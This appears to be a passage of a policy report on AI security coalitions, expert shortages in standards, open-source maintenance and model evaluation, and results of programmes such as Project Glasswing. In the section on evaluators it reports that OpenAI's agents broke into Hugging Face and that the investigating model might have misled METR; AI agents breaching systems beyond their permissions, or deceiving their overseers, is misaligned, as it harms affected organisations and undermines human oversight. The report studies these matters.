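The name SAFE is even more confusing because two bodies use it for different work. OpenSSF's SAFE-MCP catalogues attacks, and OpenSSF also lists SAFE-Framework, which is probably the same work under a broader name. The Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE is a proposed exchange for incident reports, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The Linux Foundation supports both bodies, so it was well placed to notice the clash.

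The exchange could still help with permissions later, because the proposal allows it to publish tests and machine-readable policies. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that near misses would be the most valuable reports. An agent's failed attempt at a forbidden action rarely makes the news, but it could reveal a badly set permission before anyone exploits it.

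CoSAI has recognised part of the problem. A proposal from its members, *Agent Credentials*, notes that agents present facts about themselves in many incompatible formats and that there is no shared classification of them. Companies must therefore build a separate connection for each combination. A common classification would do for agent credentials some of what OMS did for model signatures, if the other bodies adopt it.

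Each change to MCP creates work for everyone who writes about it. A release candidate dated 28 July 2026 removed the protocol's old way of opening and tracking sessions. On GitHub, imolloy listed the parts of CoSAI's guide that needed review as a result in *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*. OWASP's list and OpenSSF's catalogue presumably need a similar check by people with much the same knowledge. The groups could share one analysis of the changes instead of each doing their own.

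### The two AI-ISACs

The dispute over AI-ISACs concerns warnings about attacks and extends to the name itself. Zenity found two organisations called AI-ISAC. One is a non-profit that already operates and is about 18 months older than the other, a centre that the US government has ordered but not yet launched. The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology sector, has publicly argued that a new centre would be unnecessary duplication.

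The IT-ISAC has a reasonable case against a separate centre, because existing centres already handle AI threats and members would have to report to one more place. It also has an interest in keeping its members and its role. The argument for a separate centre is that a flaw in a widely used model could affect banks, hospitals and power companies at once, while most ISACs serve one sector. A liaison between the existing centres might meet that need with fewer staff. Zenity recommends that the two AI-ISACs work together, or at least publish who does what. That would take little work and would keep companies from sending confidential reports to the wrong organisation.

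### MOSAIC and the OpenCRE mapping

The broadest attempt at coordination began on 21 April 2026, at an invitation-only meeting that the OWASP AI Exchange organised with SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The participants formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The other founders were NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. MOSAIC counts eight founding initiatives because it lists two OWASP projects separately.

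Besides sharing their plans, the founders meant to agree on definitions of terms such as safety, security and risk, according to the SANS Institute. They also promised membership rules and chose to coordinate on GitHub. Each body remains independent, and MOSAIC can't stop any of them from publishing a competing guide.

By June, MOSAIC had produced little to help developers looking for clearer guidance. Its website described the April meeting and the decision to coordinate, but included no agreed definitions or joint roadmap. Members may have exchanged plans privately, and two months is a short time for organisations that take months to approve a single paper.

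The most concrete product is a mapping on OpenCRE, an open-source website that links related passages in different security standards. OpenCRE has one entry for each requirement, and each standard links to that entry. For example, an entry on checking who a token was issued for could lead a reader to the relevant parts of CoSAI's guide and OWASP's MCP list. Mapping ten standards this way takes ten sets of links, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 comparisons.

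The OWASP AI Exchange presented a test version of the mapping when MOSAIC was formed, so most of the work must have come earlier. The mapping is therefore better evidence of what OWASP's volunteers had done than of what MOSAIC has achieved. A mapping can help readers find related advice and help authors notice that someone has already covered a topic, but specialists from the different bodies would still have to decide together whether an agent's identity should be persistent or short-lived.

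Zenity claimed in August that no shared working group connects the six agent security efforts, which is true only if the group must be devoted to agents. It also wrote that nobody had the job of bringing their work together, but MOSAIC had taken on part of that job four months earlier. Four of the six efforts belong to MOSAIC, so it connects six of the 15 possible pairs of efforts.

Most of the documents compared here appeared before MOSAIC existed, so their inconsistencies don't count against it. The second version of CoSAI's MCP guide will be a fairer test. If the guide cites OWASP's list, uses agreed terms and explains where its advice differs, coordination will have influenced its content.

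### A registry or consolidation

Zenity proposes light coordination, such as a shared registry where each body states what problem it is working on and how. Companies that belong to several bodies would also explain what they hope to achieve in each. MOSAIC's plan to share roadmaps is close to such a registry, so the simplest option would be to invite MLCommons and the Open Secure AI Alliance to join it.

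A registry would have to list individual documents, with dates and a contact person. CoSAI would not have learned of the Cloud Security Alliance's paper from an entry reading "agent security", but would have from one reading "identity and access management for agents, August 2025". If each of the six bodies spent two hours a month on updates, the total would be 12 hours a month, far less than it takes to write a second paper. The larger difficulty is that a body may see the overlap and carry on because its sponsors want a guide with their own names on it.

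Brian Gracely of Red Hat predicted to Willing that the market would consolidate these bodies. That would free experts' time without a new committee. But market pressure on them is weak because their guides are free, so a poor guide loses no sales, and large companies can easily afford to keep their seats. Consolidation could also remove a useful second opinion along with the duplication.

The two approaches are compatible, and a registry could speed up consolidation by showing sponsors which groups do the same work. The registry is the better first step because it costs little and bodies can abandon it if nobody uses it, whereas a merger is harder to reverse.

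The model signing case suggests that shared authors and an early handover can prevent duplication, but two cases can't show how often that works. Signing had only one technical format to agree on and two main bodies, while agent identity involves many formats and more organisations. Any of these differences could explain why signing went better. Both cases also left public documents. A working group that drops a proposal because another body has already covered the subject may save weeks of work but leave almost no record of it.

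## What interviews, surveys and workload figures say about scarce experts

Interviews and workload figures help show how many hours experts spend writing a guide and what other work they put aside for it. The finished guide names its authors but doesn't record this. This evidence covers people who write standards, people who maintain open-source software and people who test frontier models. These groups need separate treatment because few people could move between them. An engineer who can repair a memory error in an encryption library may not know how to test whether a model has a hidden dangerous capability.

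### Standards writers

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study published in June 2025. People who write standards tend to favour more of them, so they chose interviewees in different positions, including members of formal bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), people at competing consortia, and users of standards in companies and governments. Interviews were one of the few methods available, since many bodies publish little about who drafts a standard and there is no public dataset of who adopts one.

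The interviewees said that civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South participated too little because of the time and money involved. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

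Five hours a week for 18 months is about 390 hours, which costs about $24,000 at the US median salary for information security analysts, excluding any travel or membership fees. A large company can treat this as a training expense, but a charity would lose an eighth of someone's working week for all 18 months before that person could argue with confidence in a committee.

The 80-hour figure comes from one interviewee in the Oxford study and may be an exaggeration, since it is twice a normal working week. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats it as a general fact about the staff of big technology companies, but cites only the Oxford study for it.

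Some interviewees said that large companies also place experts on several countries' national committees. ISO gives each country one vote, so a company with staff on five committees can influence five votes. The joint ISO committee on AI has 45 participating countries, but delegations from the Global North are much larger, and members from the Global South often abstain because they have had too little time to take part.

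Bringing in more people can slow the work at first. Some interviewees complained that newcomers who couldn't attend regularly reopened questions the group had nearly settled. ISO standards already take 18 to 36 months. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, which would help them attend regularly as well as pay the cost of joining.

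OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal standards bodies and took part in faster-moving ones instead. Interviewees said that these companies had no tradition of taking part in formal standards work and little reason to learn the procedures, since a language model works without an ISO standard. This explanation suggests that many of the companies' experts would have stayed away from ISO even without the consortia, although the consortia may have drawn some away.

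The study concentrates on bias in language models and doesn't claim that its results hold for other subjects. Some of the difficulties are specific to bias. Countries disagree about what counts as fair, and one interviewee said that a fairness test used in the United States would be illegal in Britain. A rule about which access tokens a server may accept should cause fewer such problems. The findings on time and cost probably apply more widely, because a newcomer to ISO has to learn the same procedures whatever the subject. ISO funded the study through a research grant, but the study concluded that ISO should leave fast-moving technical questions to others, a conclusion the sponsor is unlikely to have wanted.

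### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers have better figures because they can count the reports they receive. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to its executive director in Caswell (2026), *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Over 12 months it received just over 400 vulnerability reports, and 43 of them led to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. The rest still took expert time, sometimes more than the real ones, because it is often harder to prove that a flaw can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

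Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool cURL, says in Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that the work takes "hours to days per issue". At four hours each, nine reports a month would take 36 hours, roughly one person's week, and seventy would take 280 hours, close to the time of two full-time engineers. OpenSSL's monthly figure includes simple enquiries, so the true increase may be smaller, and Caswell is also arguing for more funding. But maintainers of other projects describe a similar load, and Stenberg lists more than 25 projects with too many reports, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

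Many of the reports are duplicates. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

The quality of the reports has changed too. cURL stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, after a flood of submissions describing crashes and functions that didn't exist. By April, Stenberg said the false reports had stopped and good ones were arriving in growing numbers, nearly all of them written with the help of AI. This helped cURL's users but didn't relieve its maintainers, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously invented one.

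Other projects still have the older problem. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Google still offered money, which may have encouraged people to submit reports they hadn't checked. Google is also one of the world's richest software companies, so its shortage of reviewers suggests that the problem isn't limited to projects that rely on unpaid volunteers.

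Besides handling security reports, maintainers review code changes and mentor new contributors. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their greatest worry about AI-assisted work. The estimate includes good changes written with AI, so it doesn't measure wasted time. More maintainers also said that new contributors needed extra mentoring than said they needed less, so an influx of newcomers can increase maintainers' workload before reducing it.

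### Whether the repair coalitions bring in new people

Companies responded to the flood of reports with at least five joint efforts between May and July 2026. One was NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. The other four, along with a US government programme, focus on getting flaws fixed and find people to do the work in different ways.

| Effort | Who runs it | Who does the work | Does it add people? |
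|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | The two companies, mainly for business customers | Perhaps, if they hire |
| Athena | Chainguard, with about two dozen companies | Members, with AI tools | Unclear |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation and OpenSSF | Engineers lent by members | Yes for maintainers, but not for the industry |
| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's finance arm | Vendors that banks pay jointly | Perhaps, through paid work |
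| Gold Eagle | US government | Existing agencies and partners | Apparently not |

Akrites makes the clearest demand for staff. Each member must pay a fee and lend between one and ten engineers, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. With about 20 founding members, that is about 20 to 200 engineers. They join a shared team that checks reports, prepares fixes and passes them to each project's maintainers. Akrites will itself maintain critical packages that have no active maintainer.

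These engineers are new help for a maintainer who has worked alone for years, but they have mostly been reassigned from other work, so the industry as a whole gains few people unless their employers hire replacements. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, said banks had told the company that they could now find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase, are founding members of Akrites and so have to lend it engineers. If they are as short of repair skills as the banks Castro described, lending those engineers may come at the expense of their own systems.

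Counting lent engineers may also overstate how much they can help. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that the hard part of handling reports is now deciding which are real, and that outsiders can't help much unless the maintainers already trust them. Valsorda used to lead security for the Go programming language and has had to make these decisions. A permanent team like the one Akrites plans could earn that trust over time, but engineers who rotate back to their employers every few months would have to start again.

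*Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Perez, 2026) quotes the developer Eli Schwartz, who attacked Akrites for taking projects over instead of giving maintainers the money they had lacked for 20 years. The takeover charge goes too far, because the Linux Foundation (2026) promised in its launch announcement to return fixes to each project "on maintainers' terms" and to replace maintainers only where none are active. Schwartz has a better point about money, since lending a company's engineer to a project doesn't pay the person who already runs it.

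Some money does reach open-source security by other routes. The Linux Foundation says technology companies gave $12.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that is also providing Akrites with its first money. At the US median salary for security analysts, $12.5 million would pay about 97 people for a year, though some of it will presumably go on tools.

OSERA, the banks' alliance, spends money more directly on labour. Banks often run old versions of software that the original maintainers no longer repair. The banks plan to pool their money and pay vendors to keep each version patched for 12 or 24 months. In a pilot, five banks, including Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, had the software company Moderne repair four widely used Java frameworks, which saved each bank from repeating the same work. OSERA also invites individuals to apply as paid maintainers, which could provide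 pay for some experts who now work unpaid or bring back people who had left. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) presents the alliance as a complement to Akrites, but warns that so many separate repair efforts risk fragmentation.

Athena collects reports, removes duplicates and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). One batch with patches should be easier for a maintainer to handle than forty separate emails, but the maintainer still has to judge whether each patch is safe. Many of Athena's members also take part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing or OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, so some companies both produce findings and help fix them.

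The companies behind the coalitions also overlap. IBM and Red Hat, which run Lightwell, belong to Akrites, and so does Chainguard, which leads Athena. Red Hat lists Lightwell and its membership of NVIDIA's alliance as parts of one strategy. Christopher Robinson is chief technology officer of both Akrites and OpenSSF, which could help the two avoid doing the same work but also gives him two demanding jobs.

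Gold Eagle, the government's programme, began in July as a clearinghouse for reports of flaws in important software. According to the White House (2026), it relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources". Reports go to VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's software institute, where AI sorts them before they reach analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Akrites is building its own platform on the same VINCE software, which is sensible but doesn't give either programme more analysts.

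A clearinghouse can still save time by identifying duplicates. If it finds that five reports describe the same flaw, a maintainer investigates once instead of five times. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs accepted that Gold Eagle may improve how reports are sorted, but objected that coordination "does not create the engineers" who have to install the fixes. Gold Eagle's effect will therefore depend on how much time experts now spend on duplicates. Robinson estimated that duplicates made up about 30% of the thousands of reports Akrites had received by August.

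### Evaluators of frontier models

In the last three months of 2026, several organisations wanted the same kind of evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, the non-profit Beth Barnes runs, access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each place assessors with the company. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had agreements covering five developers' models. Under the White House accord, six companies had until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

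METR is on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's, so its managers have to decide how to divide their staff between two rivals. The six companies looking for auditors may find them more easily, because the accord's first standards concern internal controls. A security consultancy or an accounting firm could check some of those without being able to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the six companies won't necessarily all ask METR.

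Governments are adding to the demand for experts. The European Union appointed 60 independent experts in June to a panel that can warn of serious risks from general-purpose models. At least 80% must come from the EU or its close trading partners in EFTA and the European Economic Area, so the EU can't fill the panel with American evaluators. California's legislature passed a bill in August that requires the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

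After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR studied the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At a minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them. METR instead had an OpenAI model do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The work took six days instead of the planned two. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called the human time available "completely inadequate".

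Deeper audits would need still more people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a rigorous audit as one in which outsiders check a developer's claims using secure access to information the company doesn't publish. It proposes four levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Even the best outside assessments in January 2026 used less private information than audits in older industries do. Embedding METR's staff at Anthropic should give them more access to such information, but it commits people to one company for longer than a single test would.

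Experts also move between the organisations that make rules and the companies that have to follow them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, advises California to strengthen its supply of evaluators. Of the 17 people in its writing and advisory groups, six had changed jobs by the time it was published, including one who went to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to a California state agency. Most of them work on policy rather than testing, and changing jobs doesn't take them out of the field, but anyone who joins a lab can no longer assess it independently.

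### Whether AI tools are easing the shortage

AI tools save maintainers time on many tasks. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use them to help check contributions, and people who use AI estimated that it cuts their review time by more than 40%. The savings were smaller on harder work, and about one in five developers thought AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

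These savings are too small to offset an increase like OpenSSL's. If AI cut the time for each report by 40%, 70 reports would take as long as 42 did before, more than four times the old load of nine. Removing duplicates at the rate Robinson estimated would leave 49 reports, which would take as long as about 29 did before. Without removing duplicates, OpenSSL would need to cut the time per report by 87% to return to its old workload. The 40% comes from people's own estimates for reviewing code, so the figure for security reports could be quite different.

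Finding flaws has become very cheap. Stenberg cites an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, before any repairs. Contrast Security sells security tools, and nobody has to check every minor finding, but the example shows how a cheap scan can create work for someone else. Project Glasswing alone has verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

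Checking AI findings may also become less work. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validating them is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have got much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Stenberg agrees that the reports have improved, but finds AI still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. Both may be right, because confirming that a bug exists is easier than deciding whether an attacker could use it.

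AI saves evaluators more time, but its work is harder to trust. Without AI, METR could hardly have read 70,000 messages in a week. But the model it used was from the same family as the agents under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Experts also have to spend time checking the model's reading. Standards writers may gain the least, because they spend much of their time reaching agreement, and faster drafting doesn't shorten disputes between national delegations.

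### Evidence that competing forums make the shortage worse

A shortage of experts doesn't by itself mean that competing forums are to blame. The SANS Institute, which helped found MOSAIC, conflates the two in its announcement of the group. It cites its 2026 workforce survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. It then argues that the harm from conflicting guidance "shows up as real incidents". But the 27% attributed their breaches to missing skills, which a team could lack even if there were only one guide.

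The SANS Institute announcement omits the number of organisations that answered and how SANS chose them. SANS sells security training, so it benefits when employers believe their staff need more of it. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employers feel short of skills, but it concerns people who defend ordinary organisations, few of whom write guides for CoSAI or test frontier models.

Readers of guidance complain about the number of forums. Rob Lee of SANS said that defenders had been reporting for two years that conflicting advice slowed them down, and participants in the Oxford interviews felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. These complaints concern the time of people who use the guides, so they are only indirect evidence about the people who write them.

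Torvalds complained that duplicate scanning wastes experts' time on the Linux kernel, and Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt made the same complaint about security teams in general. But these duplicates come mostly from researchers and companies working separately, and a coalition that combines their reports would reduce them. The problem would return if several coalitions sent the same flaw to the same maintainer. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government needed a new clearinghouse when it could have put more resources into existing ones.

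Ringler's objection is the closest of these to a claim that a new forum takes resources from an old one. None of the maintainers or standards experts quoted here describe a review that was late or never happened because the reviewer was busy with another coalition. The case that coalitions compete for experts therefore rests mainly on inference from people and organisations with several commitments, such as Robinson at OpenSSF and Akrites, or METR at Anthropic and OpenAI. The calculation in which 40 experts fall 50 hours short each week shows how such commitments could delay work, but its numbers are invented.

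Akrites could produce better evidence fairly easily, because its members know which engineers they have lent and what those engineers were doing the month before. If most came from internal product teams, Akrites has probably increased the time available for open-source repairs. If they were already maintaining open-source projects or drafting for OpenSSF, Akrites has only moved some of that time from one body to another.

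## What AI coalitions have changed in practice

Coalition work is only worth its engineers' time if something comes of it. The results that coalitions report range from a new document to a repaired flaw, and they fall into four levels:

1. Publication: the coalition releases a document, a tool or a promise.
2. Adoption: organisations outside the group that wrote it use it.
3. Change in practice: companies do something differently because of it.
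4. Better security: for example, fewer attacks succeed.

CoSAI has published its guide to MCP. A bank would be adopting the guide if it wrote the advice into its purchasing rules, and changing its practice if it then cut its agents' access to customer tables. Evidence of better security would be a finding that fewer attacks got through at banks that did this than at similar banks that didn't. Each of these steps can happen without the next. For example, a bank may adopt the guide on paper and leave its agents' access unchanged.

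Claims that a coalition has changed practice or improved security also need a comparison with what would have happened without it. Asana repaired the 2025 flaw in its own service without outside help, and a company with a competent security team would probably restrict its agents even without CoSAI.

### Guides, benchmarks and Scorecard

It is hard to show that organizations use the guides from CoSAI and OWASP, because anyone can use a free guide without telling the group that published it. Download counts would help a little, but they don't distinguish a student from a large bank. A contract that requires a supplier to follow a guide would be much better evidence. OWASP has an unusually direct route to adoption through Rob van der Veer's work on the standard for the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the standard could be using OWASP's definitions without knowing it.

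A benchmark's use is easier to trace because developers like to publish good grades. A published grade on MLCommons's AILuminate shows that someone ran the test, but not whether a poor early result led the developer to retrain the model. Model signing has changed practice at NVIDIA, but NVIDIA's engineers helped develop it, so this is weak evidence of adoption by outsiders.

Scorecard, a tool from the OpenSSF consortium, automatically checks how an open-source project is run, for instance whether a second person reviews each code change, and scores it out of ten. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with the number of reported vulnerabilities in packages from npm and PyPI, two large collections of shared code. Code review, active maintenance, protection of the main branch and a written security policy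 were the most important practices in their models. But the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

Popular packages tend to be better run, and more people search them for flaws, while a neglected package may have a clean record because nobody has looked. Finding more flaws in well-run packages therefore doesn't mean that good practices make software less safe. A fairer study would follow the same packages before and after they adopted a practice and account for how closely people were inspecting them. Until someone does that, Scorecard provides only weak evidence that a higher score makes a project safer, though it is good evidence that a consortium can build a measuring tool.

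### What the frontier labs share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 lets its members voluntarily warn each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples, including jailbreaks, clues about who is trying to break into a model, and a model's skill at cyberattacks or at acting autonomously.

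The forum named two early exchanges, in which it alerted researchers at other labs to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports. The other labs could have read these publications themselves, so the forum helped by getting them to the right people, perhaps sooner.

By February 2026 the exchange was handling more sensitive material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The forum had also used the agreement to develop advice and test data for prompts that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. If the forum's account is right, the labs have changed their practice, but the update gives neither the number of exchanges nor an example of a safeguard that a lab strengthened after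 a warning.

The most specific case is cooperation among direct competitors against adversarial distillation, where a developer trains its own model on a rival's outputs without permission and gets much of the capability without the safeguards. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a second-hand account based on a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum in April 2026 to share their methods of detecting such copying by Chinese developers.

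The labs might well have cooperated on this anyway, because distillation threatens their revenue as well as public safety. The references in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) show that all three had already raised the problem publicly that February. The forum probably made the exchange easier by giving the companies a legal framework. Meserole, who directs the forum, told Congress in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control laws allow.

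In the same testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. That would save experts' time, but Meserole heads an existing channel and would be expected to recommend this. The channel to government is even looser. In May, a Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief described briefings to agencies as voluntary and possibly informal.

The full text of the agreement is not public. A comment posted online, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell how members will enforce it, or whether they will. The forum has good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but it could publish how many warnings members sent each year, how quickly others responded and how many safeguards they changed as a result. Those figures would be of little use to an attacker and would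 show outsiders how much members use the exchange.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so they could fix important software before attackers exploited it. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA took part, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), and Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

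Much of this work is invisible from outside. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the repair never appears in Anthropic's public figures. Those figures cover only what Anthropic finds in open-source projects, and it engaged six security firms to check the results. The best evidence about Glasswing therefore concerns the part that depends least on its partners. The figures' limited coverage presumably also explains why The Hacker News reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, while Anthropic's own list of candidates is less than a third as long.

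Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers after the report | 629 |

The sharpest criticism came a week later in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has tracked the project since April. He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. He had found 202 in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over the same two months, Anthropic added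 nearly 12,000 candidates. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the rest of the ledger: another 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

Anthropic's count of 629 patches includes the 217 flaws listed as fixed in the ledger. The other 412 are probably among the 4,866 listed as reported, because the two groups add up to 5,083, almost exactly the number Anthropic says it reported. It isn't clear why those 412 lack the "fixed" label. Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them by Anthropic's count, and about one in 23 by VulnCheck's.

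The share of reported flaws that have been patched has also risen. On 22 May, the dashboard showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). Since then, the number of reported flaws has roughly tripled, and the number patched has grown more than sixfold. Maintainers have had more time to patch the early reports, so some increase was likely even if they got no faster.

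VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates. Garrity treats them as evidence that others are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sit in a queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November largely because Anthropic cleaned up its records. The clean-up is still somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to lower its published total of reported flaws. Any maintainer who received the same bug twice had to work that out for themselves.

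VulnCheck has better grounds for questioning Anthropic's accuracy. Anthropic states that 94.2% of checked findings were real, but the firms have checked only about a sixth of all candidates. The 94.2% also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

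cURL's experience shows what such reports can be like. Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that cURL had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were awaiting a decision. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would therefore put many bugs at the top of the list that don't belong there.

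Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, because it lacked people to check them. Its new service scans a project for free at the maintainers' request and leaves the checking to them. This gets more reports out, but it moves work from Anthropic's contractors to maintainers, many of whom are already overloaded.

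KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison favors KIberblick's own method, and working with 15 projects is easier than working with 680, but the difference is large enough to suggest that careful checking gets a larger share of reports fixed. Anthropic could test this by publishing separate repair rates for the reports its firms checked and those they didn't.

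Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's review when the article appeared. On 16 November it announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would shorten the time before it publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change may be unrelated to the review. Earlier publication should make the public record more current, but it also gives maintainers less time to write a patch before attackers can read about the flaw.

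Glasswing has clearly changed practice, since maintainers have released hundreds of patches after receiving its reports. Some of those patches matter a great deal. One fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that could have let an attacker forge a security certificate for any website. It is harder to tell whether maintainers would have fixed these flaws without Glasswing. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a fix appeared after its report, even if the maintainer never replied, so another researcher may have prompted some of the fixes. Many people now run similar AI tools on the same software. The strongest claim for Glasswing is that it found some flaws earlier than anyone else would have, but the public data can't show how much earlier.

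The data on attacks are also ambiguous. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The flaws may never have attracted attackers, as Garrity suspects, or maintainers may have patched them in time, which was the project's purpose. Anthropic warns that a patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it.

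### How companies scored on their promises to the White House

Another way to look for an effect is to compare members of a coalition with non-members. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison for the Frontier Model Forum. It examines 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments, most of them in 2023, on subjects such as testing models, sharing information and protecting model weights.

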